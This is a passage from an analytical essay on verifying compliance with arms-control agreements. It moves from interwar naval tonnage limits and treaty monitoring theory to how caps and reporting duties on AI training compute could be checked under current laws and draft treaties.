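The naval treaties between the world wars also relied on declared figures, but they had no equivalent of a global network of air monitoring stations and gave foreign inspectors no right to board ships. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000 tons for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Governments had to tell one another the displacement, length, beam and draught of each new battleship and aircraft carrier. The London treaty of 1930 extended this duty to smaller warships.

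A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so its hull dimensions give a rough check on its tonnage. A cruiser might be 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, sit 20 feet deep, and have a hull that fills half of a box of that size. A ton of seawater takes up 35 cubic feet, so the ship weighs 600 × 60 × 20 × 0.5 / 35, or about 10,300 tons. If it sits two feet deeper, it weighs about 1,000 tons more. A foreign attaché can estimate the length and beam from a photograph, but the draught depends on how much fuel is aboard, and the treaty weight excluded fuel.

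Italy, Japan and Germany all took advantage of this. In August 1936, an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, which had to go for repairs to Gibraltar, where the British worked out that it was well above 10,000 tons. Its real treaty weight was about 11,700 tons. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although each carried fifteen guns. The Royal Navy's chief designer is said to have remarked that the Japanese were either building their ships out of cardboard or lying. Both suspicions were partly justified, because the hulls proved so weak that the Japanese navy had to strengthen them, and the rebuilt ships weighed more than 11,000 tons.

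Germany, which had its own naval agreements with Britain from 1935, declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it weighed nearly 42,000. British naval intelligence was still using the declared figure when war broke out in 1939. The Allies learned more from survivors after sinking the ship in 1941, and captured German and Japanese records confirmed the true figures after 1945, when the treaties no longer mattered.

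Designers sometimes misjudged a ship's weight, so an overweight ship did not always mean a deliberate lie. The definitions were also open to argument. The United States listed its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each and relied on a clause allowing another 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

Governments that discovered a false report did not always act on it. After the discovery at Gibraltar, Britain made no public protest. It had no agreed penalty to invoke, and a quarrel over one cruiser could have endangered limits that it still valued. The treaties restrained the number of large ships while they lasted, because nobody can build a battleship without other navies noticing. They were much less effective at limiting extra armour and machinery inside the hulls, where other governments had to rely on the builder's declaration.

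### What makes a report reliable

The best deterrent to a government that intends to lie is a measurement it doesn't control. The precision of that measurement determines how large a lie can go undetected. The global CFC-11 estimate had an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes a year, so it could reveal a rise of 13,000 tonnes but not a single plant making 1,000 tonnes. No comparable measurement exists to check the BWC reports, so the Soviet Union could keep filing them while its programme continued.

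A false report must also have a consequence, though it need not be severe if detection is likely. Public exposure seems to have been enough to make China act against its foam makers, who were breaking Chinese law as well as embarrassing the government. Exposure would probably have done less to stop a programme that the government itself wanted. And if the only penalty is to abandon the whole agreement, as with the naval treaties, the other parties may prefer to overlook the lie.

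Threats do little to make parties report when they lack the staff or records to do so. Funding a national office to handle the work, such as an ozone unit under the Montreal Protocol, is inexpensive and reduces these innocent failures. As with missing proofs, the gaps that remain are then more likely to be deliberate.

Governments also depend on firms for much of what they report, so an agreement should require each party to legally oblige the firms that hold the data to report it, with penalties under domestic law for false figures. This includes companies that train AI models. Under the Montreal Protocol, most parties must license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, which gives customs officers records to compare with what firms declare. An unlicensed factory will not file a report, but it still has to buy raw materials. CFC-11 producers need carbon tetrachloride, and Park's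 team found that its emissions in eastern China were also higher than expected after 2013. Requiring chemical plants to account for their carbon tetrachloride sales would have given Chinese inspectors a chance to find the illegal producers without waiting for readings from Korea and Japan.

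## Which obligations suit reports and proofs

How well reports and proofs work depends a great deal on what the agreement requires, which negotiators can partly choose. A duty to account for carbon tetrachloride, for example, would have been fairly easy to check, because chemical plants sell it by weight and both buyer and seller record the sale. The ban on making CFC-11 was harder to check, because a country that makes none has no sales to record, and its honest report of zero looks the same as a false one.

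### Seven features that help

Governments can most easily produce evidence of compliance when an obligation requires an act. For example, a government that has cut up a bomber can show the pieces. It has no such evidence that it never built a certain weapon, and Iraq had almost none for the weapons it had destroyed without witnesses.

Obligations also suit reports and proofs better when they cover objects that people can count. Each entry in a list of missiles is true or false by itself, so a verifier can pick a few and check them. A list of research projects is much weaker evidence, because a project can continue under another title.

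Small violations matter less under a numerical limit above zero than under a ban. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none. Ten hidden weapons would add a tenth to the permitted hundred, but under a ban they would make the state a nuclear power. A ban does have the advantage that a single weapon found anywhere proves a violation.

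Some activities leave records because the people doing them need the figures, which is largely why South Africa could account for its enriched uranium. People do not keep comparable records of activities they refrain from.

An obligation is better suited to reports and proofs when permitted activity looks different from forbidden activity. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley notes in his War on the Rocks article. Sometimes an agreement can create the difference. According to Baker, START I required each type of missile to have features that inspectors or satellites could recognise, and some treaties allowed certain equipment only in certain places.

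The party must also be able to provide the evidence without exposing secrets it values more than the agreement. And a breach should take longer to carry out than to detect. Building a battleship met this condition because it took years and happened in plain view, but the illegal production of CFC-11 did not.

Few obligations have all seven features. Reports depend mostly on having something to count and an outside source that could contradict the figures. Proofs depend more on good records and on whether the party can show them without too much harm to its interests.

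### Six kinds of obligation

| Obligation | What helps | What is missing | Best method | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy a declared item | It is an act, and the remains look different from the original. | Destroying one item shows nothing about undeclared ones. | Proof: the owner destroys the item in front of witnesses. | A nuclear warhead, because its owner can't let anyone look inside. |
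| Hold no more than N | Inspectors can count the items, and owners keep inventories anyway. | Holding no others is an abstention, so the list may be incomplete. | Report, with random checks of its entries. | Military aircraft between the world wars, because civilian aircraft could become bombers. |
| Give notice before an act | The act has a date, and anyone who sees it happen without notice has found a breach. | If outsiders can't see the act, they won't miss the notice. | Report: the notice itself. | An activity that grows past the size requiring notice after it has begun. |
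| Keep an activity under a threshold | The limit is a number, and the operator often measures the activity for its own use. | Outsiders may be unable to measure the amount, and a party may split one activity into several. | Proof from operating records, plus a report that lists the activities. | An underground nuclear test close to the permitted size, because the local rock affects how strongly the ground shakes. |
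| Possess none at all | A single find proves a breach. | An honest party has no act to show and no items to list. | Neither alone. Reports on related materials and access to undeclared places help more. | Old weapons in a storeroom, which need no further work. |
| Refrain from a purpose or a line of research | Publications and purchases give some hints. | The same people and equipment can serve either purpose. | Neither. A report can at least identify the laboratories. | A laboratory that studies a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine. |

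Negotiators can sometimes replace an obligation near the bottom of the table with one that is easier to check. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons, but its inspectors spend their time accounting for uranium and plutonium. Coe and Vaynman explain that this works better than looking for weapons work because the plants that produce these materials are usually large, few and slow. Turning the material into a bomb takes less space and time, could happen at many military bases, and can pass for ordinary explosives testing.

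The substitute never matches the original aim exactly. Uranium accounting, for example, burdens power companies that have no interest in bombs, and it won't reveal a team of physicists designing one on paper.

### When access helps the other side attack

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, since arming is expensive and an agreement could often leave both sides equally safe at lower cost. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could open its whole territory to inspectors. They argue that the access needed to show compliance can also reveal to an enemy where to strike.

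In their model, one state may secretly try to build a new weapon, and the other offers it concessions for not doing so. Let λ be the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, k its cost, and g the advantage of having the weapon over being caught and punished. S is what the two sides save by keeping the deal, and therefore the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. If τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and one ignores the model's discount for later payoffs, the deal deters cheating when

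[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λg − k

The right side is what a cheat expects to gain, and the left side is the reward it expects to lose. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because by assumption everyone then notices, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it.

Suppose S is 10, g is 50, k is 1 and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. The monitor must be able to detect at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, it must detect seven in eight. If the chance stays at 10 percent but the weapon is worth only 25, detecting about 6 percent is enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much less the monitor needs to detect when a breach is slow or changes little.

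If satellites and spies can't raise τ to the required level, the monitored state has to let inspectors in or supply information. This openness also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond a certain degree of openness, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if assurance requires less openness than that.

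The model implies that if access revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This seems too optimistic, because the model treats monitoring as free and assumes that it never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman concede that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain.

Evidence from Iraq helps explain why a party that is complying might still refuse inspection. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had good reason to question its staff, but the answers could have helped somebody kill him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his top officials discuss whether granting a request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction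 as a sign of hidden weapons.

Britain had similar worries between the world wars. In 1932, the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. If inspectors had exposed the shortages, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it. The great powers limited large warships, which they thought they could monitor through spies and the press, but reached no agreement on armies or air forces.

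The Admiralty expected to miss small excesses in a ship's tonnage but thought that "large excess would be readily detected". The *Bismarck* later proved this wrong, so governments may have found the naval limits acceptable partly because they overestimated how well they could watch one another.

The INF negotiations show how the design of an inspection can reduce the danger of exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to only one missile plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

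The theory fits these cases well, but other explanations are possible. For example, the Soviet leadership changed between the two rounds of INF talks. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic change a larger role and argues that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or unrest can make arms control possible.

### Telling military from civilian use

The technology partly determines how much access a verifier needs and how much damage that access does. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how deeply they are integrated into the armed forces and the economy.

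They judge the first property by a technology's physical appearance, how its users develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between civilian and military use. For integration, they consider how many tasks the technology performs and how cheap it is to adopt. Nuclear technology scores low on integration because it is expensive and does a few specialised jobs. Drones score high. An inspector who visits a civilian factory to look for armed drones might therefore also learn about the power systems of commercial ones, or how many military drones the factory could build in a war.

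Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed substantially over time. Sixteen episodes involved technologies that were easy to distinguish but widely used, such as warships and aircraft. Governments often agreed to limit these, checking compliance with their own intelligence or restricting where inspectors could go. Another six involved technologies that were hard to distinguish but had limited military roles, including nuclear and chemical technology. States could accept close inspection of nuclear plants because it revealed little about the rest of their forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors for industrial espionage in nuclear technology, but raised no wider military objection.

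Only two episodes involved a technology that was narrowly used and whose military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart. One was long-range rockets from 1970. Talks on freezing missile numbers had failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet space programme and the military used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in SALT I.

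Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that, in a 1971 estimate, American intelligence pointed to differences between the rockets rather than sharper pictures. Both changes probably mattered, since better satellites could help only if there were differences to photograph.

As spacecraft became more capable, their purposes became harder to identify. Early satellites did few things, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. Later spacecraft could approach another satellite to repair it or to sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to show that it was harmless. Two more rounds of talks failed in the 1980s.

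Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of hard to distinguish and deeply integrated the "dead zone". Five of their episodes fall in it, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. The only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no real verification. The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and several cases outside the dead zone are not very informative. For instance, nobody had much interest in limiting hypersonic vehicles, so the lack of an agreement on them is weak evidence about verification.

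### Scoring 31 agreements

In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the amount of verification that 31 agreements provide. They scored the agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, the provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover.

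START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, scored 36.47, more than the average for the high-risk group. Miars and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the power to demand strict checks from the other. Agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks.

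How well an agreement can be verified also depends on what it restricts. START I limited missiles and bombers, which inspectors could count. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work with germs for peaceful purposes, so its members have to judge why a laboratory is doing that work. Stricter inspections would help, but even an inspector with full access might not be able to tell whether the purpose is peaceful.

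The scores depend on weights that the authors chose. They gave the number of mechanisms and the depth of access a weight of 2, and automatic triggers and phase coverage a weight of 1.5, because they considered these more directly relevant than the rest. Suppose one treaty gets 80 for access and 20 for independent inspectors, and another gets the reverse. If access counts double, the first treaty scores 60 and the second 40, but with equal weights both score 50. An online tool by Miars and colleagues lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. The 40-point gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention would probably survive most reasonable changes, but the gap of less than two points between START I and New START might not.

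The score measures how much checking the parties agreed to, so a high score also doesn't mean that cheating is likely to fail. Some obligations need far less checking than others. A limit on missile silos that satellites can photograph may be safer from cheating with a low score than a ban on germ weapons with a high one.

### Where a cap on training compute belongs

Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer can be required to show how large each declared run was. But the developer must also refrain from runs above the cap elsewhere, and evidence about the declared runs can't establish that it has.

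Inspectors can count chips, but training runs are harder to check. As Daley points out, a developer could split one run across several firms or countries, and each part might then look small enough to be legal.

The numerical limit makes small errors tolerable, because a run 5 percent over the limit probably produces a model much like one just under it. The greater difficulty, which a limit on warheads doesn't face, is that better algorithms let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a run at the limit of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what takes 8 × 10^26 FLOP today.

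Training a large model is expensive and hardware fails, so developers have their own reasons to keep records that would help verify the cap, such as logs of what the chips do and saved intermediate versions of the model. Like the South African uranium records, these would take work to falsify consistently.

Whether permitted and forbidden activity look different is more disputed. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because the signs of military use lie inside the software and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, but admit that violations would then be visible only after they had done damage. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that inspectors can test for sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, whereas the same computing cluster can train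 a medical model or a cyberweapon.

A cap on all large runs avoids part of this problem, because the verifier measures the amount of computing and doesn't have to judge the model's purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles instead of telling military trucks from civilian ones. That ban would have deprived civilians of cars and trucks, and a compute cap would deprive them of any useful models that needed more than the limit. The cap also doesn't make a violation visible from outside, where one run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP can look like two legal runs.

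Daley warns that even a series of bare compliance statements could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the data and analyse them later with better AI. He wants the inspected party to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Baker considers the missile treaties' lists of nuclear bases a good precedent for declaring the locations of data centres. The lists are a weaker precedent for verifying what happens inside the buildings, which would require evidence about the work itself.

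Annual reports would also be much too slow. A cluster that performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second reaches the cap in about 58 days, and one ten times as large reaches it in about six. The run produces a file that its owner can copy, so a later check may prove the breach without undoing it. Leklem and Maheshwari add that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the inspection procedures would need continual revision too.

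Miars and colleagues think that reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events are more realistic for AI than deep access to systems and training data. An agreement could support the cap with such a duty by requiring advance notice of every run above 10^25 FLOP. An unreported run that broke the cap would then be at least ten times the notice threshold, so a verifier who discovered it could show a breach without measuring the run's exact size.

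## Reporting the computing power used to train AI

A developer that must give notice of a run above 10^25 FLOP, or keep it below 10^26, has to know how many operations the run takes. Developers can estimate this by multiplying four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and some break down.

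Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, on 30,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.3 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would have taken about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP and stayed within the example limit. At 50 percent, it would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and passed the limit on the 78th day. Any utilisation above about 43 percent would have broken the limit, so a verifier who had confirmed the number of chips and the dates would still need to know the utilisation to tell whether the developer had complied.

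The developer can also calculate the computing power from the size of the model and the amount of training text. For the most common kind of language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 31 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.1 × 10^13), or about 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

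This matches the first figure, but the two methods can give different results. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and compute them again later, which can add as many as two operations per parameter per token. The chips would then perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations for the same model. The run's legality depends on whether the agreement counts the repeated work, so the parties have to settle this in advance.

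Asking for both estimates makes a false report harder to write. A developer that understates its utilisation must also understate the size of the model or the amount of training text to keep the two estimates consistent, and examining the finished model may show that this second figure is false. But the developer supplies all these figures, so somebody still has to check them against the records of the run.

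### What developers must report today

Governments have already imposed several legal duties on companies based on the computing power they use to train AI, and two states could build an agreement on these duties. The United States imposed the first through a presidential order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

| Law | Who reports what, and to whom | Who checks | Penalty for a false report | Status in late 2026 |
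|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers planning a model above 10^26 operations told the Commerce Department about training, security and safety tests. Owners of very large clusters reported their location and power. | The Commerce Department, without a system of inspections. | Prosecution under the Defense Production Act or the general law on false statements. | President Trump revoked it in January 2025. |
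| EU AI Act | A developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or when it learns that this will happen. | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test the model. | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. | The duty began in August 2025 and the power to fine in August 2026. |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations publish their safety practices and send risk summaries and incident reports to the state's emergency office. | State bodies. The law requires no outside audit. | Up to $1 million per violation. | In force since January 2026. |
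| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. | A new office in the state's financial regulator. | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations. | Takes effect in January 2027. |

Only the first two laws make the amount of computing a reason to report. California uses a threshold of 10^26 to decide which developers its law covers, but those developers don't have to tell the state how much computing each model used. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These laws might expose a company that ignored a dangerous test result, but they do little to help another country judge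 whether a training run stayed below a computing limit.

The European duty is more useful for this purpose. A developer must provide information showing that its model has reached the threshold. If it thinks the model is harmless despite its size, it must support that claim with evidence, and the stricter rules apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. Developers must also keep records of the computing power, training time and energy used to develop a model, which gives the Commission figures to compare.

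The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is reasonable when crossing a threshold only brings extra duties. It would be far too loose for a ban, because a developer that honestly reported 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP could have used 1.2 × 10^26.

The revoked American order had a different gap. It required owners to report only clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 30,000 chips in the example reach only 3 × 10^19, so their owner would not have had to report the cluster, even though it could have completed a reportable run in three months. The Commerce Department would then have had no cluster report to compare with the report on the run.

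The penalties also differ greatly. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, because the law defines a large developer as one with revenue of more than $500 million a year. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million. A fine of $1 million would hardly deter that company from lying about a valuable model, although the damage to its reputation might.

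The federal government has not replaced the 2023 reporting duty. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. In August, De Mooy (2026) criticised the government in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* for keeping the criteria secret. She points out that the government has long published numerical limits in its export controls, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A compute threshold has the same advantage, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

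Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with Trump on 29 September that calls for outside auditors. According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no detailed standards for what the auditors must test. It also assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

A Commerce Department rule of 16 November comes closer to requiring proof, though it concerns who rents chips rather than how much computing power a training run uses. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. If a data centre doesn't answer questions about its customers, the department treats it as potentially in violation. The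 data centre knows who its customers are and can easily answer, so its silence is fairly good evidence of a violation. ChinaTalk also notes that enforcement is uncertain.

### From company reports to an agreement

For such laws to become part of an agreement, each state would have to share some of the information it collects with the other side. In his War on the Rocks article, Daley sketches how this could work. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat controlled by both governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with lists of chips. If the two didn't match, the secretariat could ask for limited access. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be.

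A treaty partner would have less reason to trust these reports than a domestic regulator does. A regulator worries mainly about companies lying to the government, but a treaty partner also has to worry about the government helping them lie. Domestic laws also leave out some of the training runs that would matter most to a rival. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agreement would have to cover government laboratories explicitly.

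Daley's version is less restrictive than a cap, since declared runs could be of any size. He thinks this could appeal to two governments that both fear being surprised. But a government that expects a temporary lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, which would be much keener on the arrangement.

### Audited reports of how companies use their chips

A report on each large training run doesn't cover the rest of a company's computing, such as the thousands of small experiments that lead to better algorithms. In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, an American research group, proposed reporting all of it. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how much computing they devote to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify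 the figures. The aim is "pacing", or delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

Lifland argues that nearly every restriction on AI development short of switching off the chips depends on such reports, including restrictions that don't mention computing. For example, a company that promises to wait three months before using a new model in its own research could break that promise on unmonitored chips. Auditors therefore have to verify both that the company uses the computing they can see as reported and that it has no other computing.

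He also objects to rules that only delay large training runs. While a run waits for approval, researchers can keep improving their methods with smaller experiments, and these improvements accumulate unused. A rival might steal them in the meantime, and AI could advance suddenly once the run goes ahead. This is a good argument against relying on a limit of 10^26 FLOP alone, because the limit restricts the final run but not the research behind it.

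*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would prepare the report. The company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time and, for research jobs, the owner, the code and the datasets. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

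In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for research and development on capabilities and 19 percent for serving customers. Monitoring for misuse takes 4 percent, other research takes 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers but also produces training material, so Dean and Larsen count it toward capabilities, which brings that share to 66 percent.

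Sorting the jobs is much harder than counting the hours. Training a more capable model and experimenting with new algorithms are clearly capabilities work, but some safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a sharp definition is difficult and that many cases are borderline.

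Each report would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities group, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, so that outsiders could judge whether the company had sorted its projects correctly. If a tenth of the computing outside the group were really capabilities work, the chance that the sample included at least one misplaced project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If only a fiftieth were misplaced, the chance would be about 45 percent for one report and 91 percent over four reports. These figures assume that readers would recognise a misplaced project from its description, which is doubtful when the company writes it.

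Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because a company under a real limit would have a strong motive to get around it. They worry particularly about computing missing from the company's records and work recorded in the wrong category, either of which can happen without an outright lie. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even under heavy pressure, though this is an estimate for a system that companies have not yet built.

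It is unclear whether an error of that size would matter. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean consider a cap of 15 percent on capabilities work from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. If the 6 percent refers to a company's total computing, a company that reported 15 percent could really be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows but still far below the 66 percent in their example. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

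A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities work also allows more chips to be used as a company grows. A company that uses 60 percent of its 100,000 chips for capabilities work is using 60,000. If it grows to 400,000 chips, it can still use 60,000 under a 15 percent cap. Reporting totals as well as shares would at least make this visible.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports somewhere that lying would have serious consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. Companies should then check their figures more, since a chief executive who is liable for a false figure will want to know where it came from. This approach gives less protection against lies by the chief executive.

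These proposals cover companies in one country, at least at first. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, recommends moving from domestic to international pacing as soon as feasible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also calls for American legislation that includes auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. If Lifland is right, enforcing those limits would require something like his reports.

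Allocation reports alone would not be enough for the two states with a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A company that used 64 percent of its chips for capabilities research in a fortnight might have done one very large run or hundreds of small ones. The log behind the report would show which, so the auditor would need instructions to look for large runs as well as check the totals.

### Reporting rules in draft treaties

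The most detailed reporting rules for an international agreement come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Mandatory reports would be one source of evidence, alongside intelligence gathering, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

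These limits are far below the 10^26 FLOP that two states allow in the example. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster of 30,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 hours, and its operator would have to report any run longer than about 14 minutes.

A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, specifies what must be reported. Before a training run in the middle range begins, the state must send a new international agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It must also give the agency's staff supervised access to the training data. If the staff don't get enough access, the agency can refuse permission for the run. The report is therefore partly a compliance proof, because the agency can block a run for lack of evidence without showing that the developer planned anything forbidden.

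If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead with the training run. The agency can extend this period without limit, but the state can appeal against excessive delay. During the run, the agency may ask for saved versions of the model and may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. A state that discovers an illegal run on its territory must stop it and report it.

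The draft treaty also presumes that anyone who develops AI without the agency's authorisation and in breach of the limits is trying to build superintelligence. Purpose is normally hard to prove, but under this presumption a verifier would have to show only that the training run was too large and unauthorised.

The amount of information required is likely to be a serious obstacle. Training code is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and MIRI's draft would require all of it before the training run starts. The agency promises to keep the code confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it tells all the parties enough to judge for themselves. Governments that share Daley's fear of what a rival could learn from a few compliance statements are unlikely to be satisfied with this promise.

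The draft lets people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, which makes them fairly harmless by MIRI's standards. But they could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so compliance with the duty to report would depend largely on the honesty of small-cluster owners.

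*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a simpler scheme. Operators would report how much computing they use to a national agency and to an office of a new international body. Later, the hardware would send the figures to the operator and directly to the international office. A company could then no longer mislead that office just by filing a false report, though it might still tamper with the hardware.

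The United States and China have not agreed to report the computing power they use to train AI. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The terms quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) do not require either country to report training runs, chips or data centres. Amodei calls the channel an incident reporting hotline. It could help in an emergency, but neither government has to send regular reports through it, so neither could infer anything from the other's silence.

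### Which operations count

An agreement that limits training compute has to define training. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, used to take most of the computing. Developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it according to the results, and they have existing models write synthetic training data for new ones.

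Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 on producing synthetic data. The model is below the limit of 10^26 FLOP if the rule counts only pre-training, or only pre-training and reinforcement learning. If the rule also counts the synthetic data, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and the model is illegal.

Laws and proposals differ on which computing counts as training. SB 53 counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act counts all computing intended to improve the model before release, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises the model's parameters, which includes reinforcement learning but apparently not generating training material separately.

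The broadest definition is the hardest to evade, but it can be difficult to apply. If a model learns from text that another company's model wrote, the developer may not know how much computing went into the text. It is also unclear whether the total should include the training of the model that wrote it. Including that training could put a small model over the limit because it learned from a few pages of a large model's output, but excluding it lets a developer transfer some of a large model's abilities to a new one while counting very little computing toward the limit.

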